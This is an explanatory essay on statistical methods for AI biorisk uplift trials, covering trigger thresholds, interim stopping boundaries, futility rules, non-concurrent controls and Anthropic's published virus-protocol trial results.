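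The reviewers also suspected that an automated test of RNA sequence design had understated the model's ability. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had a two-hour limit on tool use and one million tokens, worth about $50 at the list price of Claude Fable 5.1. The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the resources. This complaint is the easiest to settle, because Anthropic could raise the token budget and see whether the score went up. A registered trigger should include that step, for instance by doubling the budget until a doubling adds less than two points to the score. Otherwise a model could stay under the threshold only because the test stopped early.

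Finally, they objected that Anthropic had not disclosed any outside assessment of chemical and biological risk, although it had given third parties an earlier version of the model to examine for other risks, such as autonomy. They wanted more experts, new automated tests and independent checks.

The quick evidence was probably good enough for this model, since even its critics accepted the conclusion. It is a weaker basis for deciding whether the next model needs a trial. Red-teaming has no control arm, so it can't show how much better a team of experts does with the model than without it, and a judgement that the model's guidance is poor depends heavily on who is judging. A company that relies on red-teaming should state beforehand which expert findings would lead to a trial.

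### Missed cases and false alarms

Suppose 40 models come out over two years, and a perfect trial would find material uplift from 8 of them. The team can require a benchmark gain of either 10 points or 5 before it opens a trial arm for a model.

| | 10-point rule | 5-point rule |
|---|---|---|
| Models with material uplift that get an arm | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Missed cases | 2 | 1 |
| False alarms, out of 32 other models | 4 | 12 |
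| New arms | 10 | 19 |
| People needed, at 75 per arm | 750 | 1,425 |

The looser rule catches one more model but requires nine more arms and 675 more people. At the Active Site trial's cost of about $12,400 per participant, the difference would be more than $8 million, though added arms should cost less than the average because much of the cost is fixed. That might be worth spending to catch a model that could help someone cause mass casualties. But a panel of 300 novices a year supplies only 600 in two years, which is too few for either rule even without a control arm. The registered plan therefore also needs a way to rank the models that set off the trigger, such as first testing those with the largest improvement on old questions.

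The trial can also miss real uplift. With 75 people in each arm and true completion rates of 40% and 20%, a two-sided test, which can detect a fall in performance as well as a rise, has about 77% power. A one-sided test, which can detect only a rise, has about 85%. Under the 10-point rule, a model that provides this much uplift has a 75% chance of getting an arm and then a 77% chance of a significant result on the two-sided test, or about 58% overall. Under the 5-point rule, the overall chance is about 67%.

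In practice the team would not know the numbers in the table. It would discover false alarms, because those models go through a trial and show little uplift, but it would not discover missed cases unless it also tested some models that didn't set off the trigger. Choosing one at random would be inefficient, since under the 10-point rule only 2 of the 30 untested models are missed cases. The team would do better to reserve an arm in some rounds for the model that came closest to the threshold without reaching it. If that model helps novices, the threshold is too high, and the team should lower it before the next release.

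## Interim analyses and stopping rules

Once a new model has an arm, the team will want to stop the trial as soon as the result is clear. Stopping early would keep more novices on the panel available for the next model and give the company its result sooner. Interim analyses make this possible, but only if the team plans them in advance and data come in early enough to act on.

### Why unplanned looks mislead

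If a model has no effect and the team runs one test at the 5% level, it has a 5% chance of a false positive. If it tests after each 20% of the participants and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%, as Pocock (1978) calculated in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*. With ten tests the chance is 19%, and with a thousand it is 53%.

The measured difference fluctuates as results come in, even when the model provides no uplift, so each interim test is another chance to mistake a random high for a real effect. Five independent tests at the 5% significance level would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time. The rate for five interim tests is lower because each test reuses the data from the earlier ones.

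Pocock illustrates how results can drift between analyses with a real trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the first of five analyses, 21% of patients had responded to one combination and 45% to the other. The rates were 45% and 47% at the third analysis, and 34% and 53% at the fifth. He also reports a survey of 40 cancer trials, in which 33 had analysed their results partway through. Of the 38 trials that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

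### Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

The remedy is to require stronger evidence at each look, so that the overall false-positive rate stays at 5%. Statisticians usually express the evidence as a *z*-value, the measured difference divided by its standard error. In a single two-sided test, a *z*-value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

A Pocock boundary uses the same critical *z*-value at every look, while an O'Brien-Fleming boundary is very strict at first and relaxes later. With five looks, the O'Brien-Fleming critical value at look *k* is 2.040 × √(5/*k*). *Samples in randomized clinical trials with interim analysis* (Saaibi Meléndez, Botero-Rodríguez and Rincón Rodríguez, 2023) gives both sets of *z*-values. The *p*-values in brackets are the equivalent two-sided significance levels.

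| Look | Pocock | O'Brien-Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 4.562 (0.000005) |
| 2 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 3.226 (0.0013) |
| 3 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 2.634 (0.0084) |
| 4 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 2.281 (0.023) |
| 5 | 2.413 (0.0158) | 2.040 (0.041) |

The lymphoma trial shows why the team has to choose between the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries in advance. Its final *z*-value was 2.06, which misses the Pocock boundary but just passes the O'Brien-Fleming one. A team that chose after seeing the data could have reported either conclusion.

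Both boundaries increase the maximum number of people the team must be ready to recruit. For 90% power with five looks, the maximum rises by 20.7% under Pocock and 2.6% under O'Brien-Fleming. The table applies these increases to a trial in which 40% of people succeed with the model and 20% without it, using a two-sided 5% test and assuming results arrive instantly.

| Design | Most people per arm | Average if the model helps | Average if it does nothing |
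|---|---|---|---|
| One final test | 109 | 109 | 109 |
| Pocock, five looks | 132 | about 75 | about 128 |
| O'Brien-Fleming, five looks | 112 | about 82 | about 111 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first interim look. According to Pocock's table, a single look halfway through cuts the average sample size by 22% if the effect is real, and five looks cut it by 31%. Testing after every pair of patients does no better than five looks.

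O'Brien-Fleming is the better default for uplift trials, because novices are scarce and its interim looks barely increase the maximum sample size. Pocock is better for detecting a very dangerous model quickly. If a model raised the completion rate from 20% to 60%, a Pocock trial would typically stop at its first look, after 26 people per arm, while an O'Brien-Fleming trial would typically stop at its second, after 45 per arm.

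### Moving a look with alpha spending

A rolling trial may not manage five equally spaced looks, since people join at an uneven rate and a developer may bring a release forward. Alpha spending allows for this by treating the 5% false-positive rate (called alpha) as a budget. The team registers a formula for how much of the budget it may have used by the time a fraction *u* of the data is in. *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs* (2021) describes two common formulas, which closely imitate the Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. With a 5% budget they are

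0.05 × ln(1 + (*e* − 1)*u*) and 2 × [1 − Φ(1.96/√*u*)]

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*.

Halfway through the trial, the Pocock-type formula allows a cumulative false-positive risk of 3.1%, and the O'Brien-Fleming-type formula allows 0.56%. If the team has to look when 40% of the data is in, the limits are 2.6% and 0.19%. Both reach 5% at the end. The sample size for each formula stays close to that of the boundary it imitates. The team may change the number and timing of looks as long as it keeps to the formula, but not because the results so far look promising.

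### Stopping for futility

A trial can also stop for futility, meaning that it is unlikely to find an effect. Each interim look for futility risks ending the trial of a model that does help, which reduces power unless the team plans for it. Beta spending, the counterpart of alpha spending, sets a budget for the risk of missing a real effect (beta). *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found that unplanned futility looks left power well below its 80% target. Planning for one interim look with an O'Brien-Fleming boundary raised the maximum sample size by only 0.4% to 3.8%, depending on the allowed reasons for stopping.

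One way to judge futility is by predictive probability, the chance that the final result will be significant given the results so far. It averages over the effects that remain plausible instead of assuming the planned effect is real. For a trial with 80 people per arm and an interim analysis after 40, a standard approximation with no prior opinion about the effect gives these probabilities.

| Successes with AI, out of 40 | Successes without AI, out of 40 | Chance of a significant final result |
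|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 79% |
| 12 | 8 | 31% |
| 9 | 8 | 6% |

A team might register a rule to stop if the predictive probability falls below 10%, which would end the trial in the last case. Predictive probability can also justify stopping early because the answer is already clear. Sokolova and Sokolov (2026), in *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, cite a breast cancer trial that stopped at 633 of a possible 1,800 patients after the predictive probability of a meaningful answer passed 80%.

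If a misuse trial stopped at 6%, the company would learn only that the trial was unlikely to produce a significant result. With 40 people per arm and those results, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would still reach about 20 percentage points. A better rule is to stop when the upper limit of the interval falls below the smallest uplift that would matter, using an interval adjusted for repeated looks at the data. Sokolova and Sokolov recommend a version of this rule for medical trials. It requires more participants than an ordinary futility rule, but the company can use the result.

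### Methods that allow a look at any time

Some methods let the team look at the results at any time, without a schedule or a spending formula. Sokolova and Sokolov explain one of them, the e-value, as a series of bets. The team starts with an imaginary dollar and pairs each person in the AI arm with one in the control arm. Before seeing each pair's results, the team bets a fixed share of its money that the model helps. If only the person with AI succeeds, the team wins the amount it bet. If only the control participant succeeds, it loses that amount. If both succeed or both fail, its money stays the same.

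If the model is useless, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in twenty. The team can therefore check the results after every pair, stop at $20 and keep its false-positive rate at or below 5%. If it expects success rates of 40% with the model and 20% without it, the best share of its current money to bet is 5/11. Eight wins without a loss would then be just enough to reach $20, though getting there would take roughly 64 pairs on average.

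This freedom reduces statistical power. Sokolova and Sokolov simulated trials with up to 200 people per arm, 20 looks and success rates of 45% and 30%, using a one-sided false-positive rate of 2.5%. The last column below converts their power figures into the number of people a single final test would need for the same power.

| Method | Power | People per arm for a single test |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien-Fleming type boundary | 86.1% | about 190 |
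| E-value | 72.3% | about 130 |
| Bayesian probability, adjusted for 20 looks | 68.8% | about 120 |

The e-value design needs a maximum sample size about 50% larger than a single test, and the Bayesian design needs one about 65% larger. The Bayesian rule stops the trial when the probability that the treatment works passes a threshold. An unadjusted threshold of 97.5% gave false positives about 13.5% of the time, and reducing that rate to 2.5% required a threshold of about 99.8%.

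*Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) reports a similar loss for the oldest method of this kind, with 79% power against 91% for a single test on 100 observations. The paper also proposes tests that avoid the loss. *A General Framework for Optimal Group Sequential Testing via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) recommends methods without a schedule for online platforms, where users are plentiful, and planned looks where each participant is costly. By that standard, most uplift trials should use planned looks, though a continuous trial of short online tasks might be an exception.

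### Early stopping exaggerates the effect

A trial that stops early because the model seems to help tends to overestimate how much it helps. In the Pocock design above, the first interim analysis comes after 26 people per arm. If 5 people in the control arm have succeeded by then, the trial stops for uplift only when at least 14 people in the AI arm have succeeded. The measured uplift is then at least 35 percentage points, although the true uplift is 20.

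The average estimate is also biased. In one of EGAP's simulations of an adaptive trial, the best treatment raised the success rate by 10 percentage points, but the average estimate was 11.9 points. Part of the error arose because the trial underestimated the control group's success rate.

An exaggerated estimate does little harm if the company would have tightened its safeguards anyway. It matters more when someone uses the estimate to compare models or to decide how far to trust a benchmark. Stopping for futility biases the estimate downward, because it is more likely when results happen to be low. This can make a harmful model look safer than it is. The team should register how it will correct the estimate and report the corrected figure beside the raw one.

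### The Active Site shortfall

The Active Site trial had too few participants because Hong and colleagues greatly overestimated how many would succeed. They based their assumptions on pilot simulations.

| Task | Assumed, control | Assumed, AI | Actual, control | Actual, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
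| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The assumed control-arm success rate for cell culture was nearly right, but the rates assumed for the other two tasks were much too high. With the assumed rates for all three tasks, about 75 people per arm would have given 90% power on a one-sided 5% test. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with the actual control rate, the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success.

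The usual formula shows how large the trial should have been. Let *p*₀ and *p*₁ be the success rates without and with the model. The number of people needed in each arm is

*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

where *z*₁ depends on the false-positive rate and *z*₂ on the power. A control rate of 6.6% means odds of 0.0707. Doubling them gives 0.1413, or a success rate of 12.4%. For 80% power, *z*₂ is 0.84. With a one-sided 5% test, *z*₁ is 1.645 and *n* is about 315. With a two-sided test, *z*₁ is 1.96 and *n* is about 400. The exact test that Active Site used would need slightly more.

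A trial with 315 people per arm needs 630 in total, about four times as many as Active Site enrolled. A panel that provides 300 novices a year would take more than two years to supply them.

### Revising the sample size from pooled results

A team can sometimes correct a bad assumption during the trial by checking the success rate for both arms combined. Because nobody sees which arm the successes came from, this check reveals almost nothing about whether the model works and has little effect on the false-positive rate.

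Active Site's assumptions implied that about 45 of its 153 participants would complete the core tasks, but only nine (5.9%) did. If a team saw that rate partway through a rolling trial and still wanted to detect a doubling, it would estimate success rates of 3.9% and 7.8%. With a one-sided test and 80% power, the team would need about 440 people per arm by the same formula. This is more than 315 because the team has to guess how the successes divide between the arms, and its guess for the control arm is lower than the actual 6.6%.

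This could not have helped the Active Site trial, because all its participants had enrolled in one batch, long before the low completion rate was clear. Adding people would have meant recruiting a second group and running the laboratory for another eight weeks.

Earlier results might have given the team some warning, but they could also have misled it. More participants succeeded at cell culture in the AI arm than in the control arm, and they did so about six days sooner. If the team had used cell culture to predict the main outcome, it would have expected an advantage that never appeared, because so few people in either arm completed the cloning task.

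A larger pilot is a better safeguard for this kind of trial. If 20 novices had tried the full sequence without AI and the true completion rate was 6.6%, there would have been a 62% chance that no more than one finished. At the assumed rate of 18.8%, that chance would have been only 9%. This pilot takes eight weeks, but a team needs only one per task.

### When an interim look saves time

The timing problem applies to any trial. Suppose *N* people join at a rate of *r* per week, and each result arrives *L* weeks after the person starts, including the time for grading. The team plans to look when it has a fraction *t* of the results. Those people will all have joined by week *tN*/*r*, so the look takes place in week *tN*/*r* + *L*. Enrolment would otherwise finish in week *N*/*r*. The look comes first only if

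*L* < (1 − *t*)*N*/*r*

Stopping enrolment early saves time only if the wait for a result is shorter than the enrolment period that remains. If the team then stops enrolling and lets everyone who has started finish, it saves (1 − *t*)*N*/*r* − *L* weeks. If the wait is longer, everyone will have joined by the time the result arrives. The team could still announce a provisional result before the last participants finish, but this gains nothing when everyone starts together.

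The table applies the rule to a trial of 150 people with one look halfway through.

| Trial | Weeks to enrol | Weeks to a result | Weeks saved by stopping | People saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-week laboratory work, all start together | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight-week laboratory work, 10 start each week | 15 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Eight-week laboratory work, 5 start each week | 30 | 8 | 7 | 35 |
| One-day task with quick grading, 10 start each week | 15 | 1 | 6.5 | 65 |

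The third trial saves seven weeks by stopping early, but it still takes 31 weeks, compared with eight if everyone had started together. Slowing enrolment to allow an interim analysis is therefore a mistake if the aim is speed. A standing panel that can supply all participants at once already saves most of the time that early stopping would. Early stopping might still be worthwhile to reduce the number of novices needed.

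Slow grading can have the same effect as a slow task. Pocock reports that nobody analysed the lymphoma trial's final response data until more than a year after the last patient joined. Software guides also allow for people who join while the team waits for results. *Two-Stage Design with Sample Size Re-estimation Using gsDesign* (2026) gives an example in which a single-test trial would need 290 people, and assumes that 75 people without results will already have joined by the interim analysis.

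### The online trial by Zhang and colleagues

The trial by Zhang and colleagues was much better suited to interim analyses. Its novices worked at computers on eight sets of biology problems, and no task took more than 13 hours. The ten who answered written questions always worked next on the set with the fewest completed answers, so results could accumulate evenly over the two months.

The effects were also large. The average score on the Virology Capabilities Test was 0.277 with AI and 0.051 without it. On a test about human pathogens, it was 0.413 with AI and 0.104 without. People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets. The exception was a long virology task, where they scored 0.534 and people without AI scored 0.582, perhaps because the team had given everyone the key research paper.

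Suppose a trial like this collected 200 answers with AI and 200 without, and 17% of those with AI and 5% of those without were correct, close to the rates that Zhang and colleagues found overall. At the third of five looks, the expected *z*-value would be about 3.0, above the O'Brien-Fleming boundary of 2.634. The trial would typically stop there, more than three weeks before the two months ended.

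That calculation treats every answer as if it came from a different person, so it overstates what ten people's answers can show about other novices. A team planning interim looks for such a trial should count people as well as answers, and its analysis should allow for the similarity between answers from the same person.

### Which error is worse

A stopping boundary keeps the false-positive rate at the level the team chose. The right level depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous model than to raise a false alarm.

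The next table shows results for 100 hypothetical models. Of these, 20 raise the completion rate from 20% to 40%, and the other 80 have no effect. Each model has its own trial, with 75 people per arm and a one-sided test. The last two columns give a weighted total of the errors, with each false alarm counted as 1.

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Missed models | Cost if a miss counts as 1 | Cost if a miss counts as 10 |
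|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4 | 9.2 | 9.6 | 93 |
| 5% | 4 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 33 |
| 10% | 8 | 1.5 | 9.5 | 23 |
| 20% | 16 | 0.6 | 16.6 | 22 |

If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as a false alarm, even a 5% false-alarm rate is too strict for a trial of this size. A rate of 0.5% is better than 5% only if a false alarm is at least 1.7 times as bad as a miss, which is hard to believe when the possible harm is a biological attack. Sokolova and Sokolov report that the US FDA's January 2026 draft guidance on Bayesian medical trials would let investigators justify a trial's threshold in a similar way, by weighing the harms of the two errors.

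*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a *p*-value threshold of 0.005, which it would loosen for direct replications and very large registered samples. This threshold is reasonable for a new scientific claim that others will build on, but it is a poor rule for deciding whether to keep safeguards on, because a company could treat any *p*-value above 0.005 as permission to relax them.

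A statistically non-significant result does not show that a model is safe. For the Active Site trial's main outcome, a standard method gives a 95% confidence interval for the uplift of about minus 10 to plus 7 percentage points. The data rule out a rise of 10 points but not a rise of 5 points, which would nearly double the control arm's completion rate.

To support a claim of safety, the team can reverse the test by assuming that the model raises the completion rate by at least some harmful amount and trying to reject that assumption. A false positive then means declaring a dangerous model safe, so a strict significance threshold such as 0.005 protects against the worse error. The guidelines suggest considering equivalence testing, a closely related method, when researchers expect little or no effect.

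The reversed test can need many participants. The table assumes a completion rate of 6.6% in both arms and an 80% chance of reaching the correct conclusion.

| Rise to rule out | People per arm at 5% | People per arm at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 77 | 144 |
| 5 percentage points | 305 | 576 |

The team has to register the harmful amount before the trial, since otherwise it could choose whichever figure the data ruled out. For a release decision, a sensible plan is to tighten safeguards if an ordinary one-sided test at 5% or 10% finds uplift, relax them only if the reversed test succeeds at 0.5%, and otherwise leave them unchanged.

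### Registering a stopping rule

Neither of the two trials discussed above appears to have used a registered stopping rule based on its results. Hong and colleagues describe one analysis at the end and no interim look. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting answers to one set of questions early because participants had found the questions online. The team members who collected the data did not see results until collection had finished, which protected the trial from unplanned looks. The stopping rules in *Principles and Guidelines* cover problems with data quality, such as high dropout, not early evidence of uplift.

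A registered stopping rule would be easy to write for short tasks with gradual enrolment. The following example is for an invented planning task with success rates of about 20% and 40%.

| Item | Registered rule |
|---|---|
| Size | At most 112 people per arm |
| Looks | Five, at equal intervals, each within a week of the last participant's session |
| Stopping for uplift | O'Brien-Fleming boundary, two-sided 5% overall |
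| Stopping for safety | Only if an interval adjusted for repeated looks rules out a rise of 10 percentage points |
| People who have already started | They finish, and the final analysis includes them |
| Estimate | Raw and corrected for early stopping |
| Access to interim results | Two statisticians and a biosecurity expert from outside the team |

The last item matters because interim results can change how people behave. Pocock warns that investigators who see an interesting but inconclusive difference may drop out or interfere with random assignment. In an uplift trial, control participants might try less hard if they heard that the AI arm was ahead, and a company might time a release to suit the trend. The outside group should therefore keep interim results confidential until the trial crosses a boundary. If it crosses the uplift boundary, the group should tell the company the same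 day, without waiting for the remaining participants to finish.

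## Comparing models tested at different times

The methods described so far apply to a single trial or to several models tested together. Companies and governments also want to know whether a new model helps people more than last year's did, and a rolling trial can recruit fewer participants by reusing controls from earlier months. Both involve comparing people who took part at different times. Random assignment doesn't protect these comparisons from bias, because people are randomly assigned to tools within a round, not to the rounds themselves.

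### What changes besides the model

By the second round, new recruits will probably have more experience with chatbots. The internet that the control arm uses also changes. A team can block chatbots and AI search summaries, as Active Site did, but it can't remove every web page written with AI. New graders may be more lenient, staff who have run the task before may explain it better, and a change in pay or in the university calendar may attract different people.

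| Change since the first round | Likely effect on control success | Likely effect on AI-arm success |
|---|---|---|
| People are better at using chatbots | Little | Rises |
| The web has more AI-written instructions | Rises | Little, because the chatbot already supplies them |
| Graders are more lenient | Rises | Rises |
| Staff have fixed a faulty kit | Rises | Rises |
| Recruits have more laboratory training | Rises | Rises, though perhaps by less |

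If lenient grading raises success rates equally in both arms, comparing the arms within a round removes its effect. Participants' growing skill with chatbots is harder to tell apart from improvement in the model, because both raise success only in the AI arm.

*Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presents Anthropic's 2025 planning trials, in which AI helped, as an update to a 2023 experiment of similar design that found no significant difference. Better models are the most likely explanation for the change, but the participants and graders also differed.

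Grading is the easiest of these changes to check when the outcome is a written plan. The team can mix some first-round plans in with the new ones and have the current graders mark them all without knowing the dates. If the old plans now get higher marks, the graders have become more lenient, and the team can use the new marks for both rounds. The team can do the same with laboratory samples only if it kept them.

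### Eight points or three

In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each arm, 7% of the control arm succeeds at the task in the first round. A year later, the team tests a new model, and 15% of the people using it succeed, compared with 12% of a new control arm.

The new model provides 8 percentage points of uplift over the earlier controls, which is significant on a one-sided 5% test. Its uplift over the concurrent controls, who worked in the same weeks as the group using the model, is 3 points and not significant. The 3-point estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about minus 6 to plus 12 points, but chance is its only source of error. The 8-point estimate also includes the effects of everything else that changed during the year.

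Suppose the new model had no effect and the true control rate had risen from 7% to 12%. A team that compared the new model's users with only the earlier controls would raise a false alarm about 33% of the time. Pooling both control groups would lower the false alarm rate to about 16%.

The larger figure, 8 points, can still be relevant to the question of how much AI in general has added since the first round. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the testing and safety report published with the model, the company measures uplift relative to what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. If the whole rise from 7% to 12% came from AI-written web pages, 8 points would be a fair estimate of AI's overall contribution since the first round. If the rise came from lenient grading, 5 of those points would not reflect any effect of AI. Data from the earlier control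 arm cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Using only concurrent controls

The simplest remedy is to ignore the earlier controls. The estimate is then

mean result with the model − mean result of concurrent controls

*Statistical modeling to adjust for time trends in adaptive platform trials* (2024) defines concurrent controls as people assigned to the control arm when they could have been assigned to the treatment under test. Comparing the treatment group only with these controls therefore relies on random assignment and needs no assumption about how success rates change over time.

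This design is expensive because each round needs a full control arm, and it doesn't make uplift figures from different rounds comparable. Suppose 15% of a model's users succeed at a task in both years, while the control group's success rate rises from 7% to 12%. The model's uplift falls from 8 points to 3, even though its users succeed just as often. A team should therefore publish each arm's success rate beside the uplift, because the danger to the public depends on both how many people can succeed and how much of that is due to the model.

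### Adjusting for time

The usual way to make earlier controls comparable with current ones is to give each period its own baseline. For a person who uses model *k* in period *s*,

expected result = τₛ + θₖ

where τₛ is the control arm's success rate in that period and θₖ is the model's effect. A new period starts whenever an arm enters or leaves. Statisticians call this a step-function model, because the baseline can jump between periods but stays level within each one.

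When the analysis adjusts for time, the earlier controls make the estimate more precise only if another arm spans both rounds. Suppose the first round had a control arm and an old-model arm, and the second has both plus a new-model arm, with *n* people and variance σ² in every arm. The team can estimate the second round's control rate directly, with variance σ²/*n*. It can also add the change in the old model's arm to the earlier control rate. This second estimate has variance 3σ²/*n* because it combines three separate averages. Weighting the two estimates by their precision gives a variance of 0.75σ²/*n*. The variance of the new model's uplift then falls from 2σ²/*n* to 1.75σ²/*n*, a reduction of one eighth. Pooling the two control groups would reduce it by a quarter, but only if nothing had changed between rounds.

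*On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* (2021) finds that this statistical model keeps the false-positive rate at its intended level if time affects every arm by the same amount. That assumption is often false in uplift trials. Here is the earlier example with an old AI model added.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Control arm | 7% | 12% |
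| Old model | 12% | 13% |
| New model | Not yet released | 15% |

The control arm's rate rose 5 points, from 7% to 12%, perhaps because web pages improved, but the rate for people with the old model rose only 1 point. The direct estimate of the second control rate is 12%. The indirect estimate is 8%, which is the first control rate plus the 1-point gain seen with the old model. The direct estimate gets three quarters of the weight, so the combined estimate is 11%, and the new model appears to provide 4 points of uplift instead of 3.

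The team also has to decide what "the same amount" means. A rise from 7% to 12% adds 5 percentage points and multiplies the odds of success by 1.81. If 30% of people with an old model had succeeded in the first round, adding 5 points would predict 35% in the second, while multiplying the odds would predict 44%. The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about a new release, so the team has to choose one before it sees the data.

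A Bayesian version called the Time Machine smooths the baselines, assuming that neighbouring periods are similar. When success rates rise in a straight line, it has more power than the step-function model and keeps the false-positive rate close to its target, according to *Statistical modeling to adjust for time trends in adaptive platform trials*. It is less suitable when the baseline jumps, as it might if a search engine added AI answers overnight.

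Medical statisticians accept simple pooling of earlier and concurrent controls when conditions are stable. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* gives the example of a short trial with an objective outcome, similar patients and a standard treatment that has not changed recently. An uplift trial that runs for a year meets almost none of those conditions. The paper also recommends reporting the result with concurrent controls alone whenever the main analysis uses earlier controls, which requires no extra data.

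### Borrowing from earlier controls

Bayesian borrowing lets the team count the earlier controls at a discount. In the simplest form, called a power prior, each earlier person counts as a fraction *a* of a current one. If *x*₁ of *n*₁ earlier controls and *x*₂ of *n*₂ current ones succeeded, the estimated control rate is approximately

(*x*₂ + *a x*₁) / (*n*₂ + *a n*₁)

The last column of the table shows the typical error (the root mean square) from chance variation and bias combined, if the true rates are 7%, 12% and 15%.

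| Weight on each earlier control | Estimated control rate | Estimated uplift | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 3.0 points | 4.8 points |
| 0.25 | 11.0% | 4.0 points | 4.6 points |
| 0.5 | 10.3% | 4.7 points | 4.6 points |
| 1 | 9.5% | 5.5 points | 4.8 points |

Borrowing earlier control data hardly improves the typical error here, because the gain in precision and the added bias nearly cancel out. It would help more if the control success rate had changed by only a point or two, but the team wouldn't know that in advance. If control success tends to rise over time, the bias exaggerates uplift and causes false alarms. If control success falls because graders become stricter, the bias can hide a dangerous model.

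Some methods set the discount from the data. *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024) compares several that borrow less when the earlier and current controls differ more. In one common form, the team gives a starting weight to each of two possibilities: that the earlier controls are a good guide to the current rate, or that they are irrelevant and any rate is equally likely. The current controls' results then shift the weights.

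With small arms, this method protects less than one would hope. If 12 of the 100 current controls succeed, the weight on the earlier controls being a good guide rises from 50% to 83%, even though the earlier success rate was little more than half the current one. This is because 12 successes are fairly likely if the true rate is near 7%, but would be only one of 101 equally likely results if all rates were equally likely. The estimated control rate is then 10.4%, and the apparent uplift is 4.6 points. If 20 current controls had succeeded, the weight would have dropped to 18%. The method can therefore give little weight to earlier controls after a large change, but it relies heavily on them after a moderate change that is still big enough to alter the conclusion.

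An ordinary significance test would be no better a check. With 100 people in each control arm, it would detect a rise from 7% to 12% less than a quarter of the time. Detecting that rise 80% of the time would take about 535 people per arm, and a team with that many controls would not need to borrow earlier ones.

### Repeating an older model

A reference arm is an arm with an older model that the team runs again in a later round. If the second round has no control arm, the team can link the new model to the earlier controls in two steps:

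(new model − old model, second round) + (old model − control, first round)

Suppose every arm has *n* people and the same variance σ². Each difference has variance 2σ²/*n*, and because the two differences involve separate people, their sum has variance 4σ²/*n*. A direct comparison of the new model with a concurrent control arm of the same size has variance 2σ²/*n*. Linking the rounds therefore multiplies the standard error by √2, an increase of about 41%. Matching the direct comparison's precision would take twice as many people in every arm. A chain of four such differences would have twice the standard error of the direct comparison.

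The linked estimate is also accurate only if the old model's effect stays the same between rounds. In the example, the old model added 5 points in the first round (12% against 7%) but only 1 in the second (13% against 12%). The linked estimate is therefore (15 − 13) + (12 − 7), or 7 points, when the true figure is 3. The estimate could instead be too low if people had learned to use the old model better and its effect had grown.

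A team that also includes a control arm can check whether the old model's effect has changed, but not very precisely. With 100 people in each arm, the estimated change has a standard error of about 6 points, so the team would usually miss a fall in the effect from 5 points to 1.

The reference arm in the second round needs as many people as a control arm would, so using it instead doesn't reduce the number of participants. A reference arm makes sense when a control arm is impractical, for instance because participants refuse to work without AI. It is also the best way to compare two models. In the example, the new model's users did 2 points better than the old model's users in the same weeks, and showing this requires no link to earlier data. *Statistical modeling to adjust for time trends in adaptive platform trials* describes a proposal by Marschner and Schou to treat a whole platform trial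 as a network, combining direct comparisons within periods with indirect ones through a shared arm.

### Retired models

Developers withdraw old models, so an outside team may have no reference arm by the third round. An agreement to keep a fixed version available for one trial may not cover a trial a year later. A model with downloadable weights avoids this problem, but it may be less useful than the leading closed models, and after two years participants may find it so poor that they stop using it.

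The team should replace the reference model before it becomes unavailable. Running the old and new reference models in the same round measures the difference between them directly, but that round needs an extra arm, and each replacement adds another step to the chain of comparisons. Developers can usually test their old models for longer than anyone else, so they are best placed to run reference arms.

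### Anthropic's virus-protocol trials

Anthropic has published the most useful series of trials for seeing these problems in practice. Biologists with PhD-level training wrote protocols for reconstructing a virus, some with a Claude model and others with only the internet. Graders scored each protocol and counted critical failures, meaning errors that would each make the whole procedure fail. The maximum was 18.

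The figures come from Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), and from the Mythos Preview card.

| Model | People with the model | Internet-only controls | Days allowed | Mean score (maximum 1) | Mean critical failures | Uplift over own controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 3.7 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 0.40 | 9.6 | 1.32× |
| Opus 4 | Not given | Not given | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 | 1.82× |
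| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 11 | 4 | 0.67, later 0.61 | 5.8, later 5.6 | 1.97× |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6 listed in April 2026 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 | Not given |
| Mythos Preview | 12 | The same 6 | 3 | Not given | 4.3 | Not given |

Anthropic gives no confidence interval or standard deviation in the text for any of these means. It published the Opus 4.5 group sizes only in April 2026, in the Mythos Preview card. It also gave two sets of results for Opus 4.5, in November 2025 and February 2026, without explaining the change in its account of the trial.

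The choice of controls can substantially change the measured uplift, as the Opus 4.5 result shows. Dividing each mean score by its uplift gives a control score of about 0.27 in the Opus 4 trial and 0.34 in the Opus 4.5 trial. Anthropic attributed the rise to the longer deadline and calculated each model's uplift from its own trial's controls. With the Opus 4 controls, the uplift for Opus 4.5 would have been 2.44× instead of the reported 1.97×, putting it above the 2× that Anthropic had registered as an important signal.

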